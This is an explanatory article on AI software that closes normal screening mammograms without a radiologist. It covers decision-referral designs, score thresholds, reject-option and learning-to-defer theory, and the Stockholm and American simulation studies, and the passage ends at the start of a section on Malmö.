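# AI That Clears Normal Mammograms Without a Radiologist, and Decision-Referral Screening

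## Screening mammography and what it means to close an exam without a reader

Screening mammography uses X-rays to look for breast cancer in women who have no breast symptoms, before they or their doctors can feel it. European countries offer it through organised programmes, which typically invite women aged 50 to 69 every two years. In most of these programmes two radiologists read every set of images, although very few of the women turn out to have cancer. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 99.4% of screening examinations in Norway end with a negative result.

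Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now rank these exams by how suspicious they look. Most programmes that have it use it to help radiologists. A more radical use is rule-out, in which the software reports the least suspicious exams as normal and no radiologist reads them. Such an exam is called a closed exam. Some designs also let the AI act on the exams it finds most suspicious. One system that closes exams has held a European certificate since September 2026.

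### From four images to a diagnosis

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German pathway. A woman has two images taken of each breast, one from above and one at a slant. Two radiologists read the four images independently, which is called double reading. If neither finds anything suspicious, she gets a normal result. If either does, the two readers and a head radiologist discuss the exam at a consensus conference. The programme recalls her for further tests, such as ultrasound, magnified views or magnetic resonance imaging, only if the exam still seems suspicious after that discussion. Some recalled women then need a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for the laboratory.

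Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women through this pathway at 12 German sites. Out of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their exam discussed at a conference, 42 were recalled, 10 were recommended for biopsy and 6 had breast cancer. Roughly two thirds of the women whose exams were discussed were not recalled, and about six in seven of those recalled did not have cancer. More than half of the women had at least one reader who used AI support, but the rates among the others were similar, at 38 recalls and 6 cancers per 1,000. False alarms are much more common among women attending for the first time. In the group read without AI, the estimated recall rate was 97 per 1,000 at a first screen and 26 at later ones.

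Norwegian radiologists flag fewer exams as suspicious and find about as many cancers. Two readers each score each breast from 1 to 5, and the exam goes to a consensus meeting if either gives a score of 2 or more. In 2024, the programme sent 7.2% of exams to consensus, recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63% (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*).

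Other programmes settle disagreements differently. In 2015 and 2016, the programme in Córdoba, Spain, had no consensus step and recalled a woman if either reader wanted it, according to *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)*. Dutch readers may reread the exam, try to agree between themselves or pass it to a third reader, as *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* explains. Of the five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, three sent only disagreements to arbitration and two sent every proposed recall. In four of the five, reading was not blinded, so the two readings were not fully independent. A finding that AI does as well as double reading therefore depends partly on how double reading was done locally.

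The evidence favors a second reader, but not overwhelmingly. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* conditionally recommend double reading over single reading. In the 2019 evidence summary behind that advice, the Commission pooled three accuracy studies in which two readers caught 83% of cancers and one reader caught 75%, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Three cohort studies also favored double reading, with about 172 cancers per 100,000 mammograms found between screens, compared with 220 after single reading. The accuracy studies all date from the film era. The guideline group also noted that a second reader adds less when both readers are highly experienced.

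Reading a normal exam is quick. Hovda and colleagues found a median of 25 seconds per reading in Norway. Even if each reading took a minute, screen-reading for the whole country would take 6.5 person-years, about 9% of the work of radiologists at its breast centres. A recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. They estimated that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take up more time than replacing one of the two readers would save. The number of exams that AI clears is therefore a poor measure of the labour it saves unless it is reported with the recall rate.

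### Counting the cancers that screening misses

Cancers in a screened population fall into groups according to when they come to light. A screen-detected cancer is one that doctors find through recall. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen, often because the woman has noticed a lump. Larsen and colleagues also count as interval cancers those diagnosed 6 to 24 months after a recall that found nothing. For Norway in 2017–2021, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* gives the following rates per 1,000 screening exams:

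| Outcome | Per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|
| Recall | 33 |
| Screen-detected cancer | 6.2 |
| Interval cancer | 1.8 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening flags. Larsen and colleagues studied 122,969 exams with 752 screen-detected and 205 interval cancers, so double reading had a sensitivity of 752 out of 957, or 78.6%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, and in the same data it was about 97%. Because cancer is so rare, even a specificity of 97% means about four false alarms for every cancer found.

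Without the interval cancers, this sum would have come to 100%. That is roughly the situation in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), whose German archive contained only screen-detected cancers. Double reading had found all of them by definition, and the average single radiologist had found about 87% in the data from two sites held out for testing. Testing an AI system on such an archive can show that it misses cancers the radiologists found, but not that it detects cancers both radiologists missed.

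Interval cancers matter even more once a programme actually closes exams without a reader. If AI wrongly closes the exam of a woman with cancer, no second reader or conference can catch the error, and that round's records don't show it. The cancer turns up months later as an interval cancer, or at the next screen, and may be larger by then. Researchers can't tell how many women this happened to by counting screen-detected cancers, so in a trial they have to wait for the interval cancers.

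Not every interval cancer results from a mistake, though. Some grow quickly after the screen, and others are present but do not show on a mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 17% had been missed and 22% had shown minimal but significant signs. In 41%, they could see nothing even in hindsight. A Swiss review, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reports that 31% were potentially missed and that such figures depend heavily on how much the reviewers know about the case. An interval cancer after a closed exam is therefore a reason to look at the images again, but it does not prove that a radiologist would have caught it.

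Cancers found at the next screen are even harder to classify. The British services recorded 876 screen-detected cancers, 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers at the following screen among 115,973 women. Some of those 789 must have been visible at the first screen, while others had not yet begun. Counting them all as misses lowers sensitivity from 72% to 44%, even though the mammograms were read in the same way. Sensitivities from different studies can be compared only if the studies count the same categories of cancer.

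### How four images become one score

Much of the research on rule-out has used Transpara, a commercial system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) describes how an early version worked. It first searched the images for calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and soft-tissue masses, using older image-analysis methods together with convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from many example images. A second set of networks then classified each finding, and the system combined the results into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole exam.

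*Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* describes a newer version that gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. A look-up table converts the highest region score from any of the four images into the exam score, so one high-scoring region is enough to raise the exam score, even if the other three images look normal.

The company calibrates the scale so that each score holds about a tenth of all screening exams, which makes the score a ranking. An exam with a score of 3 belongs, roughly, to the third least suspicious tenth, and its chance of cancer is far below 30%. Among 9,581 exams from Malmö in Sweden, Lång and colleagues found 1.4 cancers per 1,000 exams with scores of 1 to 5, which made up 53% of the exams, and 13.6 per 1,000 with scores of 6 to 10.

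"Low risk" has no fixed meaning on this scale. Lång and colleagues used it for scores of 1 to 5, while *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* uses it for 1 to 7. The ten steps are based on a finer raw score, so researchers can also set a cutoff between two whole numbers. Other products have their own scales. The system that Leibig and colleagues tested, from the German company Vara, scores each exam between 0 and 1. On any scale, someone must choose the score below which exams are closed, and that choice determines how much work is saved and how many cancers are missed.

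### Who makes the final decision

The designs in the table all let AI close exams. They differ mainly in what happens at the suspicious end of the scale.

| Design | Least suspicious exams | Exams in between | Most suspicious exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out alone | AI closes them | Radiologists decide | Radiologists decide |
| Rule-out plus rule-in | AI closes them | Radiologists decide | AI sends the woman to recall |
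| Rule-out plus safety net | AI closes them | Radiologists decide | Radiologists decide, after an alert if they call the exam normal |
| Full decision referral | AI closes them | Radiologists decide | AI makes the positive reading; the consensus conference decides on recall |

Other designs keep at least one human reader on every exam, so a radiologist can still catch what the software misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on one such design, the Swedish MASAI trial, which used AI to decide whether each exam got one reader or two. The results were good, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 under standard double reading, but they do not show that exams can safely go unread, because a radiologist read every one.

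Rule-out alone is the simplest design. On the exams that AI closes, a programme can only lose findings that radiologists would have made, including some cancers and some false alarms. Any extra cancers have to come from the exams that people still read. In the Spanish trial *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), AI reported the low-risk exams as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Because such a trial makes both changes at once, a higher detection rate is not evidence that closing exams without a reader helped.

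Rule-in also removes the radiologist from suspicious exams. Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) simulated this on Danish mammograms in *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*. Radiologists read only the moderate-risk exams, while normal exams were cleared without a radiologist and suspicious ones led straight to recall. If the AI wrongly flags an exam as suspicious, the woman goes through an unpleasant, unnecessary recall, but the error comes to light within weeks, whereas a cancer it misses in an exam it clears may stay hidden for two years. The literature also uses "rule-in" for the milder step of offering extra imaging to women with high AI scores after two radiologists have called their mammograms normal, as in a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues summarised in the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*.

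With a safety net, radiologists still read the suspicious exams. In the version Eisemann and colleagues studied, the radiologist first reads the exam without help. If the radiologist calls it normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspect area marked, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. The same software tagged the least suspicious exams as "normal", but radiologists remained responsible for reading those too, so the tag did not close the exam. Eisemann and colleagues separately calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. This hypothetical scenario combines rule-out with the safety net.

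Leibig and colleagues used the term "decision referral" for the general idea that AI should handle the exams it confidently classifies as normal or suspicious and refer the uncertain ones to a radiologist. Their simulation treated both kinds of confident call as automatic. In the product they had in mind, a confident negative would appear as a prefilled normal report and a confident positive as a safety-net warning, and the radiologist would make the final decision. They also modelled only one of the two readers. An exam is closed without a reader only when the AI's "normal" result replaces both, so no exam is closed this way if the second radiologist still reads everything.

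## How score thresholds decide which exams are closed

An operating point is the score below which the software closes an exam. Suppose a programme screens N women, of whom C have a cancer that screening could detect. If n exams fall below the threshold and k of them contain a cancer, then:

- closure rate = n / N
- share of cancers above the threshold = 1 − k / C

In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) use these two formulas to judge software that removes exams from the reading list. Computer scientists call the second figure "recall", but in screening that word means inviting a woman back for tests.

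A programme wants both figures to be high, but with a given AI system it can only trade one against the other. Raising the threshold only adds exams to the closed group, so n and k can grow but not shrink. In an early test of Transpara, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) estimated that closing exams with scores of 1 or 2 would remove 17% of the reading but close 1% of the exams with cancer. Closing scores of 1 to 5 would remove 47% of the reading but close 7% of the exams with cancer. To close more exams without closing more of those with cancer, a programme needs software that ranks exams more accurately.

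### Why almost every closed exam is cancer-free

In a hypothetical programme, 100,000 women are screened and 600 have detectable cancers. The AI system closes the 60% of exams that score below its threshold. Of the cancers, 98% score above the threshold, and the other 12 are among the 60,000 closed exams. The remaining 59,988 closed exams are cancer-free, so the negative predictive value, the share of normal results that are correct, is 99.98%.

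Suppose the programme picks the 60,000 exams at random. It closes 60% of the cancers, or 360, and 99.4% of the closed exams are still cancer-free. That is thirty times as many missed cancers as with the other method, but the negative predictive values differ by little more than half a percentage point. Even a value of 99.9% would mean 60 closed cancers, a tenth of those that screening could have found. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) calculated a negative predictive value of 99.9% for American radiologists working without AI, who had missed about 9% of the cancers.

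A more informative comparison is between the cancer rate among closed exams and the rate among all exams, which are 0.2 and 6 per 1,000 in the example. The lower rate is based on only 12 cancers, so chance affects it considerably. Shafie and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit for the true rate, using an exact method known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 12 cancers in 60,000 closed exams, the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 0.38 per 1,000, or 23 cancers.

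Small studies can't show that cancer is very rare among closed exams. On a Canadian archive, Shafie and colleagues' best system closed about 950 exams, with an upper limit of 7 cancers per 1,000, which corresponds to one cancer among the closed exams. That limit is well below the archive's overall rate of 25 per 1,000 but above the rate in an ordinary screening population. To show with the same confidence that closed exams contain fewer than 0.2 cancers per 1,000, researchers would need about 23,000 closed exams with no cancers.

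### The rising cost of closing more exams

If the AI ranks exams well, the least suspicious tenth contains very few cancers, the next tenth a few more, and so on. A programme considering a higher threshold therefore needs to know how many cancers are in the additional exams it would close. The average cancer rate across all closed exams understates the risk of the change.

Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, reanalysed a simulation by Yala and colleagues on 26,540 American mammograms. In the simulation, AI closed the lowest-scoring exams, and a single radiologist's original decision stood for the rest. The table rescales the results to 100,000 women, of whom 700 have cancer. In each row, the last two columns count only the effect of the latest 10,000 exams closed.

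| Exams closed | Sensitivity of AI and radiologist together | Further cancers lost | Further false alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | – | – |
| 10% | 90.1% | 4 | 400 |
| 20% | 89.5% | 4 | 400 |
| 30% | 88.0% | 11 | 500 |
| 40% | 85.9% | 15 | 600 |
| 50% | 82.7% | 22 | 600 |
| 60% | 78.5% | 29 | 600 |

When AI closes half the exams, the programme misses about 55 cancers that the radiologist had caught, or 1.1 per 1,000 exams closed. The fifth and last step of 10,000 exams accounts for 22 of the 55, or 2.2 per 1,000, which is twice the average. The number of false alarms avoided for each cancer missed also falls, from more than 100 in the first step to fewer than 30 in the fifth. The overall pattern is clear, but the original sample had fewer than 200 cancers, so the figures for each of the first two steps are based on about one patient.

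Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, compared two thresholds on 114,229 mammograms from one American site. Their preprint, *Triage with AI*, gives the counts. The lower threshold closed 36% of the exams, which included 49 cancers, of which radiologists had caught 30. The higher threshold closed 75%, which included 223 cancers, of which radiologists had caught 141. Only the cancers that radiologists had caught are a loss compared with normal practice. That loss was 0.7 per 1,000 exams closed at the lower threshold, and 2.5 per 1,000 among the additional exams closed at the higher one.

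Bernstein and colleagues chose the higher threshold because it maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common criterion known as Youden's J. This is a poor way to choose a threshold for rule-out. Where the sum peaks, closing a few more exams would close the same share of the exams with cancer as of those without, so the last exams closed are as likely to contain a cancer as an average exam in the archive.

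The preprint sets the lower threshold so that the total number of cancers found would not fall if radiologists found 30% more cancers among the exams they still read. Its estimate that closing 36% of exams would lead to no additional missed cancers therefore depends entirely on that hypothetical improvement.

### When software should decline to decide

Engineers had a theory of when a machine should leave a case to someone else long before AI could read mammograms. In the classic treatment, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the rule that gives the fewest errors for a given number of "rejections", cases the system declines to classify.

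Suppose that every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection, meaning the system passes the case on, carries a smaller penalty, c. Let p be the probability that a case is positive. Answering "negative" is wrong with probability p, so its average penalty is p, and it beats rejection only when p is below c. Likewise, answering "positive" beats rejection only when p is above 1 − c. The system should reject everything in between. If c is 0.2, for example, it answers "negative" below 20%, answers "positive" above 80%, and rejects the rest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system needs to determine only which side of each cutoff the probability is on, not its exact value, so cases at 88% and 96% get the same answer.

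This version of the rule would be unsafe for screening because it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. With c at 0.2, it would clear every woman whose chance of cancer was below 20%. That is nearly all of those screened, including many with cancer.

*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) assigns a value to each kind of error and each kind of correct answer, and derives a rule with two thresholds. The system answers "negative" below the lower threshold and "positive" above the upper one, and declines to classify the cases between them. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positive cases a system flags against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. At that point, the slope of the curve equals a ratio that depends on these values and on how common the condition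 is.

Tortorella tested the rule on diabetes data with seven sets of costs. With four of them, the lower threshold came out above the upper one, so rejecting cases was never worthwhile. With the other three, error costs were higher relative to the value of correct answers, and the band of rejected cases widened as those costs rose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the band ran from 0.20 to 0.25 with the lowest of these three error costs and from 0.10 to 0.90 with the highest.

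Decision referral applies the same two-threshold rule to mammograms, with radiologists taking the rejected cases. Rule-out alone uses only the lower threshold.

### Whether the radiologist would do better

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejected case. This is reasonable if whoever reads the rejected cases is always right, or is wrong equally often on every kind of case. But radiologists find some cancers much harder to see than others.

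In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replaced the fixed penalty for referring a case with the human's expected error on that case, an approach they called learning to defer. One of their examples is software that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. The older approach would refer such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, it may be better for the software to decide despite its uncertainty.

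In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) first assumed that all errors are equally bad and that using the expert's time carries no penalty. They proved that the software should then refer a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software's own best answer. If every referral instead carries the same fixed penalty, the problem reduces to Chow's. Two thresholds on a mammogram score are closer to Chow's rule, because they treat exams with the same score alike, even if radiologists would find one of them easy and the other very hard.

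Screening needs a version that counts reading time and doesn't treat all errors as equal. For an exam with a given score, let:

- p be the chance that the woman has a detectable cancer
- s be the chance that the radiologists would catch it
- f be the chance that they would recall her if she had no cancer
- M be the harm of missing a cancer
- F be the harm of a false recall
- R be the cost of the radiologists' reading

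The expected cost of each action is then:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Close the exam | pM |
| Refer it to radiologists | R + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fF |
| Recall the woman directly | (1 − p)F |

Closing an exam is better than referring it to radiologists when **psM < R + (1 − p)fF**. The left side is the harm from cancers that the radiologists would have caught. The right side is the cost of their reading plus the harm from false alarms they would have raised. Recalling the patient directly is better than referring the exam when **(1 − p)(1 − f)F < R + p(1 − s)M**, meaning that the harm from false recalls the radiologists would have prevented is smaller than the cost of their reading plus the harm from cancers they would have missed.

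The hardest number to settle is how much catching a cancer is worth relative to correctly clearing a healthy woman. M. Fan and colleagues estimated this ratio by assuming that experienced radiologists already strike the right balance between missed cancers and false alarms. They got 162 for American practice and 111 for European double reading. Both figures are rough, and they describe how radiologists behave, which may not be what women would choose.

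Suppose F is 1, M is 111, and radiologists would catch 80% of the cancers among low-scoring exams and recall 1% of the healthy women. Suppose also that R is 0.02, since double reading takes a minute or two and a recall takes about an hour. Closing an exam is then better than having radiologists read it only if the chance of cancer is below about 0.34 per 1,000. The average of 0.2 in the earlier example is below that limit, but exams just under the score threshold might be above it. If reading time were left out, the limit would fall to about 0.11 per 1,000, and even the average would be above it.

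The case for closing exams depends heavily on how much a programme values its radiologists' time. Fan and colleagues left reading costs out of their calculation, and the combined system did worse than the radiologist alone at every closure rate in the table above. The difference was very small at the lowest closure rates, and they suggested that the savings from reading fewer exams might make up for it.

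The upper threshold depends on how many cancers radiologists miss in high-scoring exams. With the same costs, suppose radiologists would recall 30% of the healthy women with such exams. If they catch 95% of the cancers in these exams, direct recall is better than leaving the decision to them once the chance of cancer exceeds about 11%. If they catch only 80%, the threshold falls to about 3%.

### How a weaker reader can still help

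The AI can satisfy the inequality for closing an exam even if it is no better than radiologists overall, as long as it can identify a group of exams on which radiologists would add too little to justify their time.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, made this argument using photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. For each image, they subtracted the algorithm's error from the estimated human error, then gave the algorithm the images with the largest differences. Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, and giving it images freed doctors to provide more opinions on the rest.

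In that experiment, people improved the result even though the algorithm was the stronger reader. An algorithm can also help when it is the weaker reader. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2022), in *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography*, found that their system would come close to the average radiologist as a sole reader, but would not do better. They set the threshold very low, aiming to keep 99% of cancers above it. Across three archives, only two of the cancers that radiologists had caught were in exams the system closed. Its mistakes on exams above the threshold did no harm, because radiologists still read those.

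This is also why a system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its closure rate. Accuracy is often summarised by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen exam with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. The area reflects scores across the whole scale, whereas rule-out depends mainly on the few cancers with the lowest scores. Shafie and colleagues trained one network five ways on an American and Australian archive. The version with the smallest area, 0.714, closed 14% of exams at a threshold meant to keep 98% of cancers. Its training had penalised it for giving cancers scores near or below the threshold. The other four versions had areas of 0.722 to 0.728 but closed only 7% to 10% of exams.

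Radiologists will find more cancers with this kind of filter only if they read the remaining exams differently. They might, because cancer is more common in those exams. In the hypothetical programme, the rate rises from 6 to nearly 15 per 1,000.

### A low score is not a certain prediction

The cost inequality uses the probability of cancer, but AI systems produce scores. Transpara's score is a ranking. Shafie and colleagues' network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but they trained it on batches in which a quarter of the images showed cancer, so its outputs don't match the cancer rates in a real population. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct.

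Developers therefore usually choose the threshold by trial. They take a set of exams with known outcomes, find the highest threshold that keeps, say, 98% of the cancers above it, and then test it on other exams, where it can fall short of that target. Shafie and colleagues chose theirs on a part of the Canadian archive with only 30 cancers, so meeting a 98% target meant missing none. When they applied the threshold for the conventionally trained version to the other 119 cancers, fewer than 98% scored above it. A separate threshold, chosen to keep 95% of the cancers, also fell short of its target. The closure rate can also vary between places. With the same threshold, Pedemonte and colleagues' system closed 42% of exams in one archive and 20% in another.

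Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show how far to trust the system on a particular exam. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for doubt. One is ambiguity, as when dense tissue may be hiding a tumour. More training examples may not help if the images don't contain the answer. The other is novelty, when an exam is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because it comes from an unfamiliar scanner. Scores in the middle of the scale can reveal ambiguity but not novelty, since a network can give an unfamiliar image a very low score. A separate check before scoring could compare each exam with the training images and send unusual exams to a radiologist.

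Some measures of uncertainty add no information beyond the score itself. Raghu and colleagues' simplest measure multiplied the score m by 1 − m. The result is highest when m is 0.5 and falls towards both ends of the scale, so setting a limit on it is equivalent to setting two thresholds on the score. To learn more, developers need other information, such as how much the output changes when they randomly switch off parts of the network.

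Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested a design with separate thresholds for the probability of cancer and for uncertainty (*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, Radiological Society of North America press release, 2025). The AI closed an exam only if the probability was low and recalled a woman only if it was high. Both decisions also required the same level of confidence in the probability. Two radiologists read all the other exams. Verboom explained that they used the second threshold because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability alone is not always a good guide to certainty.

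The uncertainty measure caught some cancers that the score alone would have missed. A 67-year-old woman with an invasive tumour had a score of 40, too low for the AI to recall her, but her exam went to the radiologists because its uncertainty was 0.86. The measure missed ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, in a 52-year-old woman, although one of the two original radiologists had noticed the resulting calcifications. The AI gave her exam a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain, so under this design no radiologist would have read it.

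## Early feasibility studies and the Swedish simulations

Around 2019, researchers began using early versions of the software to test whether AI could close exams. They ran it on stored mammograms with known outcomes rather than using it to close exams in live screening. They tried different thresholds and counted the cancers that scored below each one.

### The first tests, and an American variant

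The trade-off described above between reading saved and cancers cleared as normal comes from Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues. They had no screening archive and instead pooled nine earlier experiments in which 101 radiologists had rated mammograms for research. About half the radiologists were American and half European. The pooled set had 2,652 exams, 653 of them from women with cancer. About half the exams came from screening and half from ordinary clinical practice. The software was Transpara 1.4.0, and the research team included staff of its maker, ScreenPoint.

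A quarter of these exams showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in a screening programme. The 17% and 47% reductions in reading make sense as shares of the normal exams, which ScreenPoint uses to calibrate the scale. They can't be shares of all the exams, because too few of those with cancer or benign lesions scored low enough. The saving would be about the same in a real programme, where nearly every exam is normal.

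At the lower threshold, the AI cleared nine of the exams with cancer, or 1%. Six radiologists had read one of these nine in the original experiment, and none had recalled the woman. Some of the cancers in the collection had been found through a lump, ultrasound or tomosynthesis, so the researchers thought their percentages might be too high for cancers found by mammography screening.

They also estimated how closing exams would affect the radiologists' accuracy. They changed every rating of a closed exam to the lowest possible value and recalculated the average area under the ROC curve. The area was noninferior, with a margin of 0.05, at every threshold except the highest, where radiologists would read only exams with a score of 10. At that threshold the AI would have closed 27.5% of the exams with cancer, yet the area fell by only 2% and narrowly missed noninferiority. The test was weak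 because closing exams also removes false alarms, which raises the area and offsets some of the loss from missed cancers.

*A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms* (Yala, Schuster and colleagues, 2019) is the American simulation behind the threshold table in the previous section. It used a more realistic archive of 223,109 consecutive screening mammograms from 2009 to 2016, with cancer diagnoses from a regional tumour registry. Yala, Schuster and colleagues trained their own model to pick out cancer-free exams. Pedemonte and colleagues summarise the result as 19.3% of mammograms closed at a sensitivity of 99%, close to what Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues had found with different software and a very different set of exams.

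American radiologists recall many more women than European ones do, so rule-out can also prevent false alarms there. Pedemonte and colleagues, most of whom worked for Whiterabbit.ai, designed their system to do this. They trained it on 123,248 mammograms. It used the new images, the woman's age and, where available, her previous mammogram and its result.

At their largest test site, in St. Louis, closing 41.6% of exams would have prevented 31.1% of the false recalls, or about 35 for every 1,000 women without cancer. In a British archive, it would have prevented 17.1%, or only about 5 per 1,000, because double reading there already cleared 97.1% of the women without cancer. Unnecessary biopsies would have fallen much less than recalls, by 7.4% in St. Louis, evidently because doctors had resolved most of the preventable false alarms with more imaging. The team first released the work in 2022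 and published a journal version, *A semiautonomous deep learning system to reduce false positives*, in 2024.

### The Karolinska simulation

In August 2020, Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues, mostly from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, published *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms*. They used software from the South Korean company Lunit that gave each exam a score between 0 and 1. In their simulation, the software cleared 60% of exams without a radiologist, and none of those exams had a cancer that radiologists had found at screening.

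Dembrower (2022) describes the study's sample in *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Screening*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study. The team started from a register-based cohort of all 499,807 women whom Stockholm County had invited to screening between 2008 and 2015. Among the women examined at Karolinska University Hospital, they took the 547 with breast cancer who had attended two consecutive screening rounds. Of these, 347 had screen-detected cancers and 200 had interval cancers. They then added 6,817 randomly chosen healthy women.

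Cancer was about ten times as common in this sample as in screening. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each healthy woman as eleven, which gave a simulated population of 75,534 women, about 0.7% of them with cancer. The weighting makes the closure rate realistic but adds no evidence. The closure rate is still based on 6,817 healthy women, and the share of screen-detected cancers missed is based on 347 patients. Dembrower warns against running statistical tests on the simulated population as if all its members were real.

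The table gives the results for four thresholds. The last column shows cancers per 1,000 exams in the latest tenth of exams that the AI would close.

| Lowest scores closed | Screen-detected cancers missed, out of 347 | Published 95% interval | Missed per 1,000 exams in the latest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 70% | 1 (0.3%) | 0.0–4.3% | 0.1 |
| 80% | 9 (2.6%) | 1.1–5.4% | 1.1 |
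| 90% | 14 (4.0%) | – | 0.7 |

In the cost example in the previous section, closing exams was worthwhile only if they contained fewer than about 0.27 cancers per 1,000 that radiologists would have caught. On those assumptions, a programme could raise the share of exams closed from 60% to 70%, but not from 70% to 80%. The numbers are small, so one or two more missed cancers among the exams added between 60% and 70% would make the first increase not worthwhile either.

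Dembrower was willing to consider a higher closure rate. The thesis describes the 4% missed at a closure rate of 90% as relatively small compared with interval cancers, which make up 28% of all cancers among women invited to screening. But the 14 missed cancers would add to the interval cancers that screening already fails to catch.

The study included women with cancer only if they had a mammogram from an earlier round, no more than 30 months before diagnosis, so it left out cancers found at a woman's first screen. According to Dembrower, this requirement raised the interval cancers' share of the total from 20% to 37%. The team needed the earlier mammograms for the other half of the study, on extra imaging for women with high AI scores. Among the women whom both radiologists had cleared, the 5% with the highest scores included 53 of the 200 who later had interval cancers. More sensitive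 imaging might have found these cancers, but nobody did that imaging, so they can't be counted as certain gains when compared with the cancers that rule-out would miss.

Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, reviewed the study for the UK National Screening Committee and judged the evidence on AI in screening to be poor in quality overall. One of their concerns was that researchers had selected cancer patients and healthy women separately. Dembrower replied that choosing the healthy women at random removes bias. This is a good answer for the closure rate, since a random sample with the right weights should resemble the whole group, but it does not address the missing first-screen cancers. The team also did not fix the 60% threshold in advance. They tried several cutoffs on the same women and reported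 how many cancers each one missed.

### What later papers mean by its sensitivity

The claim that AI missed no cancers at a closure rate of 60% applies only to the 347 screen-detected cancers. It leaves out the 200 interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found either.

This qualification soon disappeared. The abstract of Dembrower's thesis describes the result as 60% of mammograms cleared "without missing any cancer", although the chapter on the study has the correct wording. Ridley, in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, opened with much the same claim for readers of the trade press, then labelled the figures correctly in a table. Other papers changed the numbers:

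| Where the figure appears | Share of exams closed | Sensitivity | Cancers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 60% | 100% | 347 screen-detected |
| Freeman and colleagues, abstract | 50% | 100% | Those radiologists detected |
| Freeman and colleagues, results table | 60% | 100% | 347 screen-detected |
| Freeman and colleagues, results table | 80% | 97.4% | 347 screen-detected |
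| Pedemonte and colleagues | 60% | 80.1% | Not stated |

The first four rows are compatible, because if the lowest 60% of scores included no screen-detected cancers, the lowest 50% didn't either. The last row must count something else, presumably interval cancers as well, because none of the screen-detected cancers scored below the 60% threshold. The 80.1% therefore doesn't mean that AI would miss a fifth of the cancers radiologists now find.

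The review *Adoption of artificial intelligence in breast imaging* states that AI can reliably identify 47–60% of mammograms as normal while missing up to 7% of cancers. These figures appear to combine the 47% and 7% from Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues with the 60% from Stockholm. The 47% and 60% come from different products, and one of them comes from a collection in which a quarter of the exams showed cancer.

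### The Malmö simulation

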